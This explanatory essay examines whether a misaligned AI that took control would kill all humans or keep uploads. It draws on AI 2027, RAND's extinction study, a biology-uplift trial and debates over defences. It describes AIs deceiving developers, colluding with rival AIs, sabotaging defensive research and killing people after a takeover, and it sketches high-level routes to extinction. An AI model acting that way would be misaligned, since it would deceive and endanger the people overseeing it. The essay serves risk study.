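# Whether advanced AI would kill biological humans, and whether human uploads would survive

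## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Many AI safety researchers think that companies may soon build AI systems more capable than any human, and that such systems could end up with goals nobody intended and take control of the world. These researchers disagree about what would happen to people after that. Some expect every human to die. Others think the AI might well leave people alive, or might keep them as digital copies of their brains running on computers.

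*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed scenario, includes both outcomes in one of its two endings. In the scenario, AI systems gradually take over research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company, and the story then splits. In the "race" ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, largely because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4, the successor makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and by the end of 2029 a merged system named Consensus-1 has no rival. People live very well until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 needs the room they take up for its factories and solar panels. It releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, drones kill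 the survivors in their bunkers and submarines, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". A footnote adds, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died."

*AI 2027* calls its whole story "one of many possible futures". It was an attempt to predict accurately, and it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it does not forecast the plague, the drones and the scanning robots specifically. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, doubted that a plague could wipe out humanity so neatly. Kokotajlo (2025), the lead author, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that the real events would probably be "a lot less... clean", perhaps more like a messy war, and that the authors had been under pressure to keep the story simple.

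Most critics challenged the dates instead, and the dates have held up fairly well. In August 2026 the same group judged that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as the story (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount the story doesn't reach until five months later. None of this is evidence about the ending, because a group can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether an AI in control would kill anyone.

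### How an AI could end up with the wrong goals

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Researchers who expect real AI systems to become misaligned point to how developers train them. Developers set a modern system tasks, reward results that look good, and adjust the system to produce such results more often, rather than writing its goals into it line by line.

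Holden Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, published on Cold Takes, considers a judge who rewards answers that seem honest and accurate but is sometimes mistaken. A system trained this way might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to give whatever answer the judge will believe. Pleasing the judge earns as much reward as honesty when the judge is right and more when the judge is wrong, so a long enough training run favours it. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 goes wrong in much the same way. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and its developer, OpenBrain, can check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Agent-4 ends up treating the company's rules roughly as a profit-minded executive treats regulations.

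None of this requires the AI to be stupid or malicious. Karnofsky's example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue aimed at checkmate in the sense that it picked moves from plans that led there, without any desire to win. Such a machine's skill at finding plans is separate from its goal, so an engineer could reverse the scoring and the program would search just as well for the quickest way to lose. Philosophers use the term "orthogonality thesis" for the general idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

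The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not show that the systems companies train will have bad goals. Cold Takes concludes that the default outcome is bad only by assuming that developers take no specific countermeasures. *AI 2027* says there is no consensus about which goals early human-level systems would have.

### Four questions that people run together

Kaveh (2026), a physicist who finds the extinction scenarios highly unrealistic, complains in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that people who predict extinction put their effort into showing that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals could exist. Kaveh says they then take the killing for granted and cover it in "two or three vague paragraphs". Kaveh has a point about how little space the killing gets. *AI 2027* is as long as a short book, but it covers the plague, the drones and the brain scanning in three sentences.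 A lot has to happen between "a misaligned AI is in control" and "everyone is dead", so it helps to ask about each step separately.

Whether an AI could kill everyone depends on pathogens, weapons, geography and how well people defend themselves, not on the AI's motives.

An AI that could kill humans would not necessarily want to. A nuclear-armed state could kill most of the people in a small neighbouring country tomorrow, but it usually has no reason to. Consensus-1 does have a mundane reason to kill people, which is that they occupy places where it wants to build.

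An AI with a reason to clear people out of the way might still spare some of them, because it may also have a weaker reason to keep them. For example, a builder who drains a pond may first pay someone to move the newts.

We also need to define who counts as spared. Consensus-1 keeps copies of its victims' brains, but whether this counts as sparing them depends partly on what it does with the copies and partly on what one thinks a person is.

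Published probabilities often don't separate these questions. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two and presents one as an echo of the other. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gives a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will stop people from living normally within a year, "because you are dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage such as a major war. Only Hubinger's estimate is limited to extinction, since Shlegeris's also covers a war that most people survive.

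*AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports a third, still broader estimate from Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Jurkovic thinks that without a deliberate slowdown, the chance that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 is about even. Someone could accept that estimate and still think extinction very unlikely, if they thought nearly all of the probability was for disempowerment without extinction.

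### Takeover, mass death and extinction

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over human affairs, against human wishes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a slightly narrower definition in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He excludes cases where AIs buy their power from humans in deals that they mostly honour, and cases where digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power. By this definition, digital people have almost no power after a takeover, and they run on whatever machines the AI allows them.

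An AI takeover need not kill many people. In *AI 2027*, December 2027 is the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future, and the killing starts about two and a half years later. In between, most diseases have cures, poverty has ended and people live on a luxurious basic income. To most of them, the developers seem to have solved the alignment problem. The takeover would have been just as complete if Consensus-1 had continued to tolerate humans instead of killing them with a plague.

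Mass death is the death of most people alive, and extinction is the death of every human. Mass death can happen without extinction. If the drones in *AI 2027* had missed a few thousand people in remote places, humanity might have recovered its numbers, or at least survived for a while. An AI might also spare some people on purpose. Greenblatt describes one that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere as its industry grows, but keeps some humans alive in a shelter.

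Many people could also die without an AI takeover. A rogue AI might start a pandemic while trying to take power, and then fail. Greenblatt expects that such failed attempts could kill many people before any attempt succeeds. Greenblatt also expects the danger to grow with the number of separate rogue systems, because one that stands to gain from a pandemic is enough to cause one.

### Uploads, stored scans and preserved brains

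A biological human is a person living in an organic body, as everyone alive today does. An upload is a human mind running as a brain emulation, which is a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain. Buterin points out that the graphics accompanying *AI 2027* have mind uploading available by 2029, so by the time of the plague a person could have swapped their body for a humanoid robot, with continuous backups to a second robot on Mars. That person would be an upload, and no germ could infect them.

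A stored scan is a recording of a brain's structure that is detailed enough, in principle, to emulate the brain, but is not running. The copies that Consensus-1 keeps are stored scans if its robots recorded enough detail for the "revival" that AI 2027 mentions.

A preserved brain is the physical organ, preserved with chemicals or cold so that someone might later scan or revive it. The best-known case is James Bedford, an American psychology professor who died in 1967. Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, keeps Bedford's body in liquid nitrogen.

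Uploads, stored scans and preserved brains are vulnerable to different things. An upload stops when its computer stops. A stored scan lasts without power as long as its storage medium does, but the person in it has no experiences until somebody decides to run it. A preserved brain also depends on somebody else's decision, and if it is preserved by cold, someone has to keep topping up the coolant in the meantime.

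Once uploads exist, the word "extinction" becomes ambiguous. The last biological human might die while a million uploads lived on, and whether humanity was then extinct would depend on whether uploads count as human. Anyone who gives a probability of extinction therefore has to say whether they are counting uploads.

### A rule for counting the dead

In footnotes to the same rough notes, Greenblatt does say when uploading counts as death. People who consent to uploading have not died, but those an AI uploads without consent have, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. This includes being fine with what happens afterwards, so someone who would not have minded the copying itself but strongly dislikes the life that follows counts as dead.

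The rule also counts a physically healthy person as dead if an AI alters their mind without informed consent and makes them an extremely different person, or does something to them that they would consider as bad as death. Greenblatt's example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain so that they highly approve of the AI.

Under this rule, extinction means that every human in the universe is dead in that sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. This includes slow declines, such as when a takeover leaves scattered groups of people too small to sustain themselves and the last person dies 150 years later. It does not include humans knowingly choosing to die out when they could carry on.

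Greenblatt also does not count humans or human-like beings that an AI might create later with no real descent from people alive now. *AI 2027* describes possible examples, human-like creatures that the AI breeds to sit in imitation offices and approve of everything they see. It calls them "to humans what corgis are to wolves". If only these creatures remained, humanity would presumably still count as extinct under Greenblatt's rule, even though the AI has stored human genomes to work from.

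Whether the victims of Consensus-1 count as dead depends on what the AI does after 2030. As long as the scans sit in memory, nobody is emulating them, and on the most natural reading everyone is dead. If Consensus-1 runs the copies in 2040 and gives them lives they would accept, nearly everyone struck down by the plague counts as not having died, and the scenario's footnote was right. If it runs the copies only to experiment on them, and they hate it, they still count as dead. Reviving even one person on acceptable terms would be enough to avert extinction, provided it happened within 300 years of the takeover.

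These results are odd, but any rule that counts some uploads as survivors will produce a few like them, because whether a person has survived stays unsettled for as long as their scan exists. A harder problem is finding out what a person would accept on reflection. The AI cannot ask the biological person after killing them. It can ask the running copy, but it could also have altered the copy to get a grateful answer. The rule counts such tampering as death, which is right in principle, but an outsider might be unable to detect it. The rule also assumes that a running copy can be the same person as the one whose brain the robots scanned, which some theories of personal identity deny.

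## Whether plague, war or a ruined climate could kill everyone

In *AI 2027*, a plague kills most people within hours and drones kill the rest, which makes extinction look easy. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examines how hard it would be. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon wrote it as researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute best known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer also wrote a shorter account of the project for Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

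The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for any tool an AI might have. The researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They didn't count a collapse of civilisation if some people survived and could rebuild. They then wrote out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change in turn.

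### What RAND found

The nine nuclear-armed states hold more than 12,000 warheads, and Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI somehow launched all of them, some people would probably survive. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit everyone directly, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

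Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter, but scientists disagree about how bad it would be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the field, describes both sides. One group of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people. Another expects the fires to produce much less soot, and so a milder effect. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so even the higher estimate could leave 3 billion survivors. The world's stockpile is also far below its 1980s peak of more than 70,000 warheads. An AI that ran its own factories could build more warheads, but RAND's verdict is about existing weapons.

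The RAND team could not dismiss disease, writing "we cannot rule out the possibility" in report passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Vermeer writes that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. But communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the AI would still have to reach them.

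If an AI only sped up the warming that people already cause with carbon dioxide, humans would move to wherever they could still live, even the poles. But industry can also make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute to it.

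Vermeer's team also drew up four requirements that an AI would have to meet in order to kill everyone:

- It would need extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that do the damage, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would need to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing until too late.
- It would need to keep running after the people who maintain its power supply and computers had died.

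The team concluded that the attempt would fail if an AI lacked any one of these. Vermeer still thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

RAND's findings are more mixed than its sceptical overall message, which press coverage mostly repeated. Of the three routes, one fails, one might work, and one would work for anybody who could make enough gas without being stopped. These findings count against the hypothesis that no such scenario exists. RAND's scepticism rests mainly on how likely an AI is to meet all four requirements at once.

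### The last few thousand people

A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave about 820,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion people. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species, so there would be at least a hundred times as many survivors as needed. Such a plague would be much deadlier than any in recorded history. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the toll of the 1918 influenza at 1 to 5 percent of the world's population. The epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90 percent of the people living there.

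How deadly a disease is to the people who catch it may matter less than how many people never catch it. If it reaches a fraction *r* of the population and kills a fraction *f* of those it reaches, then out of *N* people the number of survivors is

*N* × (1 − *r* × *f*).

If every infected person dies, so that *f* is 1, but one person in a thousand escapes infection, 8.2 million people survive, ten times as many as in the first example. For only 4,000 to survive, both *r* and *f* have to be within about one part in two million of 1. Making a pathogen deadlier doesn't kill people who avoid infection, such as those on a remote island who have stopped letting boats land.

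Killing the last survivors would be the hard part, because they would be the people who were hardest to reach. Some would live far from everyone else, some would have been at sea, and some would have had a bunker and enough warning to use it. If people noticed a disease late, they would have less time to isolate themselves, but some communities have little contact with outsiders even in an ordinary year.

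Combining attacks would kill fewer people than multiplying their death rates suggests, because whatever protected people from one attack may also protect them from the next. If one attack killed 99 percent of people and a second killed 99 percent of the survivors, 820,000 people would be left, and a third would reduce that to 8,200. But these figures assume that each attack is as likely to hit survivors of the last one as anyone else. A village that escaped a plague because it was remote would also be a poor target for a missile. According to the RAND report, combinations would still make extinction easier. In its example, a pathogen might not need to stay more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear weapons then struck any surviving population centres. This would work much better against survivors who gathered in towns than against those who scattered.

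On the other hand, even 820,000 survivors may struggle to recover if they are scattered. If they survived through luck or natural resistance, a city of ten million would have about a thousand of them and a town of 50,000 would have five. They would have to find each other and feed themselves without electricity, deliveries or hospitals. Three thousand people on one island with farms and fishing boats would have much better prospects than the same number of strangers spread across a continent. The RAND report also says humanity might well die out even if enough people survived to rebuild, because such a small group would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster.

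ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews combined catastrophes and still calls total extinction "a very high bar". But most of the research behind that judgement concerns undirected disasters, such as epidemics and famines, in which nobody hunts down the survivors. An AI could search satellite images for smoke and tilled fields, send machines to look for survivors, and try another method when the first failed. No single weapon would then have to be nearly perfect, and the outcome would depend mostly on how long the AI could keep searching.

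RAND's researchers doubt that an AI could search for survivors for long. They expect that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI would avoid this problem if it had robots that could run power stations and repair each other. Otherwise, it might lose power while hundreds of thousands of people were still alive.

Isolation would not protect people from some dangers. Heating the whole planet is one, because it would affect even remote islands, and only people with a sealed shelter and a supply of power would survive. Another might come from synthetic biology. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a call by leading biologists in 2024 to halt research towards one class of artificial organism, which they feared might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. Nobody has built such an organism, but it could destroy the food supply even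 of people it never infected.

### How much AI helps with biological weapons

Expert estimates of the danger from engineered disease vary widely, even without a hostile AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two researchers who judge the chance of full extinction from an engineered agent "extremely low". The philosopher Toby Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century, which critics consider too high. None of these experts had much data. Experiments can, however, test whether AI makes the laboratory work easier.

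The largest public trial took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Their only training covered safety and how to use a chatbot. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, with the safety filters switched off.

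Only four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). But the people with AI tended to get further before they failed, and more of them succeeded at growing cells. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

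So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. The pooled estimate is more informative, and it makes a very large average benefit to beginners unlikely, at least with mid-2025 models.

The result surprised people because the same generation of models had done well on written tests. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes a test on which several of these models beat most expert virologists at troubleshooting practical lab problems. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can phrase a precise question and notice a wrong answer, while a beginner often can't do either. In the trial, models frequently gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

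*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), another RAND publication, reaches a more alarming conclusion. Brent and McKelvey held long conversations with three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance for a procedure that someone could also use to produce dangerous viruses. They think safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, meaning skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complicated chemistry for a bomb. They also object that the usual tests don't measure how much AI helps people who already have some skill.

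*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues, in contrast, that assessments usually underrate tacit knowledge. On this view, a weapons programme depends on fitting many stages together and on a team that can sustain the work, so a model that explains one stage well helps with only a small part of the problem.

The trial supports the sceptics on one narrow point, that accurate instructions do not reliably produce results in the lab. Its participants had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey tested, and most still failed. But they were students who were paid by the hour and forbidden to study at home, which makes them a poor proxy for a determined group with money and some training, and neither work tested such a group.

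Developers have become more worried as their models have improved. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that, in its own trial, Claude Opus 4 had raised people's performance 2.53-fold on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, and the company tightened its safeguards. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the company's lower threshold, for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The higher threshold, for novel weapons, is the relevant one for extinction, because no known disease comes close to killing everyone. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

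All of this evidence measures how much an AI helps a person. A superintelligent attacker would plan the attack itself, and most of what held the novices back would not apply to it. It would recognise its own mistakes. It could direct experienced staff who didn't know what they were working on, or robots if capable ones existed. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, even for people using AI.

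If every participant with AI had succeeded, the trial would still have been almost no evidence about whether an epidemic could kill everyone. It would have shown that many more people could start one, which would be dreadful news. Killing the last survivors would not be easy even for a superintelligence, because no designer can test a disease on the whole human population beforehand. A weapon that killed all but one person in 10,000 would be an astonishing technical success and would still leave about 820,000 people alive.

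### Weapons under AI control

An AI that meant to use existing weapons would first have to gain control of them or influence the people who command them. The RAND report describes several ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI models a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. An AI might deceive the people in charge with propaganda about an enemy's intentions or with falsified technical data that looked like an attack. Later, if safeguards were weak, it might also take control of nuclear systems through computer networks without permission.

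*Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that by May 2026 AI systems were entering military decision-making and work related to nuclear stability. The report, which drew on workshops with more than 300 participants, classes military decision support and "nuclear-adjacent systems" as high-risk uses that need independent review, auditable records and meaningful human control. Decision support leaves the final choice to a person, but AI may also shorten the time that person has to make it. Someone with only a few minutes to decide may have little option but to trust the AI's output.

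This makes nuclear war more likely but no more lethal. However badly an AI might advise a president, and however language models behave in simulated nuclear crises, the war would still be fought with the same 12,000 warheads, so RAND's reasons for expecting survivors still hold.

Autonomous weapons, by contrast, can search for people. They are usually defined as weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. No treaty specifically bans them, and none is close. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate binding rules. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported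 a binding agreement or were open to one. A group of experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding.

A treaty would affect how many autonomous weapons existed for an AI to seize and how accustomed armies were to letting them fire without human approval, though it might not restrain an AI that had already taken control.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an imagined war in which autonomous drones do most of the killing and no AI has rebelled. Countries automate their mines, farms and factories, so they trade less and have less to lose by fighting. Drone fleets of tens of millions guard the borders. Leaders who want to look tough program the fleets to counterattack immediately if anyone crosses a "red line". One counterattack crosses another red line, which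 sets off another counterattack, and so on. Leaders who try to stop the process look weak at home, and the machines keep fighting as the people of their own countries die, until almost everyone is dead.

The scenario depends heavily on the early step in which factories stop needing people. Today's drones run out of ammunition and charge fairly quickly without human crews to support them. To keep hunting for survivors, drones would need an automated industry to build, arm and repair them. An AI would need the same industry to keep running after people were dead.

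### When humans intend the killing

Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, and they sort possible AI-related omnicides by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or the AI itself. The categories cover every case, and a case that fits more than one goes into the earliest on the list. An intention to kill some people counts as intent even if the killing then spreads much further than anyone wanted, so the drone war belongs under states.

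A story illustrates each category. In the one where nobody intends to kill, machines gradually take over the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and people starve. In the one about institutions, robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases a disease after vaccinating its staff. In the one about individuals, a small group practices destroying humanity in simulated worlds until its plan works.

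Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out chemical attacks in the 1990s, hoped to kill everyone except its own few thousand members, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes. It failed partly because it lacked the ability, which a capable AI that followed instructions could provide. The AI would not have to be misaligned, because RAND's first requirement, the objective of extinction, would come from the people instructing it.

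These stories differ in how many people die. The war between states kills "almost all humans", the disease released by the company kills "most humans", and the plot by individuals kills "most or all". In the story where AI systems form the intention themselves, Critch and Tsimerman unambiguously have every human die. The AI systems win a global war with the help of human allies, govern the survivors pleasantly for a time, and build a robot economy that doesn't need people. After that, they use up the living world, including humans, as raw material, and nobody can resist by the time they kill the last humans.

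### Killing after winning control

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on the danger of human extinction, thinks RAND overlooked the possibility that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later. Its reply begins with the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The raid killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. Conquerors rarely kill everybody in the territory they want, because they only have to show enough strength to end resistance. The Observatory argues that an AI could do the same and, once in control, could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

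The organisation also objects to RAND's list of routes to extinction, since a very capable AI wouldn't have to choose among nuclear war, disease and climate change. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly suspects that the greatest direct risk of extinction may come from technologies nobody has developed yet. The objection is fair, but pointing to unknown weapons doesn't show that they would work. The argument about control is stronger because it doesn't depend on such weapons.

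Rotterdam is a selective example. Dutch soldiers had already fought for four days when the bombs fell, so the raid caused only part of the Dutch losses, and other peoples have fought on through far heavier losses. More importantly, the Dutch surrendered because they expected to go on living under occupation. People who knew that an AI meant to kill them all would have no reason to surrender. The AI would have to hide its intention, be strong enough for surrender not to matter, or form the intention only after people had surrendered.

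These objections affect how many people a takeover would kill, but the Observatory's argument would hold even if that number were much higher. If a takeover killed one person in ten instead of one in 8,000, more than 7 billion people would still be alive and under the AI's control.

Most of the difficulties that RAND found are smaller for an AI that already governs the world. It controls the chemical plants, so it can make greenhouse gases without having to deceive inspectors. Before harming anyone, it can register, move or confine people, including the isolated communities that a plague would miss. It can keep human workers alive until it has machines to replace them. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 waits about two and a half years after humans lose control before it kills anyone. If some people hide, the AI has no deadline for finding them. In past genocides, killers who already controlled the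 victims' territory didn't need advanced weapons.

After a takeover, an AI might not even have to want extinction to cause it. RAND says that extinction would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". That is reasonable while humans run the world and would react to a poisoned atmosphere. But as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, an AI in control might change the environment on a huge scale for its own purposes and kill people through indifference.

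The reply assumes that the AI has won, and it gives no reason to think a takeover is likely. RAND's constraints still apply to an AI that is weak, closely watched or dependent on people who could switch it off. For such an AI, trying to kill everyone would be a slow, conspicuous and unreliable way to gain power.

If taking control requires few deaths, as the Observatory argues, then an AI that seeks only control doesn't need to kill everyone, though the Observatory doesn't draw this conclusion. Extinction would have to serve some further purpose or result from something else the AI was doing, and it would happen when humans no longer posed much of a threat.

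## Whether defences, rival AIs or dependence on human labour would prevent it

An AI would have to win control before it could take its time hunting for survivors, and people would presumably resist. By then they might have much better defences than today's and powerful AIs of their own. The AI would also need people to keep its power on and its computers working, unless robots could do those jobs.

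### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* that the AI 2027 scenario gives its leading AI the power to wipe out humanity by mid-2030 but leaves everybody else about as easy to kill as people are now. Yet the scenario's own graphics show cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with defences such as sensors, lamps and air filters.

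Early versions of this equipment exist. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove germs from indoor air. With automatic tests, people could learn within hours that they were infected, and sensors could detect viruses nobody had seen before. New treatments could strengthen people's immune systems in advance. Buterin guesses that cleaner air would cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a further factor of 3 because infected people would isolate immediately, and even a crude boost to immunity by a further factor of 1.5. Each measure would reduce the transmission left by the others, so together they would cut it by a factor of 18.

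Whether 18 is enough depends on the disease's basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if each case leads to more than one new case, and dies out if it leads to fewer. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, the usual textbook figure is 12 to 18.

Suppose a disease has a reproduction number of 15. One case leads to 15, those lead to 225, and eight rounds of infection would produce about 2.6 billion cases if the disease never ran short of people to infect. Buterin's defences would together divide the reproduction number by 18, so each case would lead to about 0.83 new ones. A thousand cases would then lead to about 830, those would lead to about 690, and the outbreak would end after roughly 6,000 infections in total.

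The margin is thin, though, and a gap in the defences can remove it:

| Defences in place | Transmission falls by a factor of | New cases per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15 |
| All three, everywhere | 18 | 0.83 |
| All three, but clean air in only half the places where people catch the disease | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Clean air and better immunity, but the tests miss the disease | 6 | 2.5 |

There is a serious risk that tests will miss a disease made as a weapon, because its designer will try to get it past them. The diseases in *AI 2027* spread without symptoms until almost everyone has them. Buterin thinks sensors that read the genes of every virus in the air would make it very hard to spread such a disease unnoticed, and that all three of his factors could be much higher. But the factors are guesses, and he puts their combined effect at "perhaps 10-20x". At the bottom of that range, the disease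 in the example would still spread.

Buterin calls a biological war with an AI "extremely dangerous" even with the defences, and accepts that they wouldn't stop mosquito-sized killer drones. But he argues that they don't have to work perfectly, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably fail in part.

Deterrence only works if the AI has something to lose. Survivors who could bomb its power stations, or a rival AI that could exploit its mistake, would make a failed attack dangerous for the AI. If it already commanded every army, survivors could do little to punish it, and it could try again. Deterrence therefore protects people much better before a takeover than after one.

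Buterin names three preconditions for the defences to work:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, must run physical security, including protection against germs and drones, and they can't all be puppets of the leading AI.
- The leading AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- It must not control the supply of information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

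He thinks local control could hold or fail, depending on whether governments buy everything from one contractor. He is more hopeful about stopping hacking, because developers could use AI to find the flaws in their software before they release it, though he admits most security experts are less optimistic. Against persuasion, he wants people to have an AI on their own computer that is loyal to them and checks what they read. Politicians and officials would need one most urgently.

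None of the three preconditions holds by the time Consensus-1 attacks. After a takeover, almost by definition, no independent police forces are left to resist the AI. Buterin's argument is best read as a reason to doubt that an AI would take over, and it is much less reassuring about what would happen if one did.

### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly AI close behind the leader could foil any particular attack, and that Buterin's preconditions would rule out a sudden, total victory. But he doubts that they would stop the AI from winning the war that followed. For example, France might have an unhackable power grid, but it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the combined industries of the United States and China.

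His main objection is that there may be no friendly AI close behind. In his scenario, the leading companies spend 2028 buying, partnering with or crushing their competitors. The cures and gadgets of 2029 come almost entirely from misaligned AIs, and humans never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made the same point in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. If defensive technologies threatened the AIs' plans, the AIs "could fail to produce them, or produce poor versions". Like the Existential Risk Observatory, Demski also expects a superintelligence to have better options than any that humans can list, so blocking one plan would do little to protect them.

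Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubts that people would build defences in time even without sabotage. He points out that Covid did not lead to massive investment in protection against the next pandemic.

Whether a friendly AI could stop a hostile one would also depend on how far behind it was. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month gap is too long when AI is improving so quickly, since the stronger AI could find a strategy the weaker one had missed. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

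Tom Davidson, who researches how quickly AI could transform the economy, replied that six months "seems fine", because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out and the AI's takeover would face similar delays. This is convincing for a takeover that relies on factories and robot armies, but less so for one that relies on hacking or persuasion, which might take an AI only a few weeks.

Davidson also thinks that sabotage would be risky for the AI. Suppose OpenBrain's staff asked their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and had human experts draw up their own list. If the experts' list included an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and they could train it to stop. That training might even remove the misalignment.

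Kokotajlo answered by comparing an AI to OpenAI. Outsiders can easily list reforms that would stop the company from gaining too much power, and OpenAI isn't carrying out most of them, but people disagree about what that proves. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that mattered. Some employees would conclude that it was evil, and the rest would think its priorities were reasonable but different from theirs.

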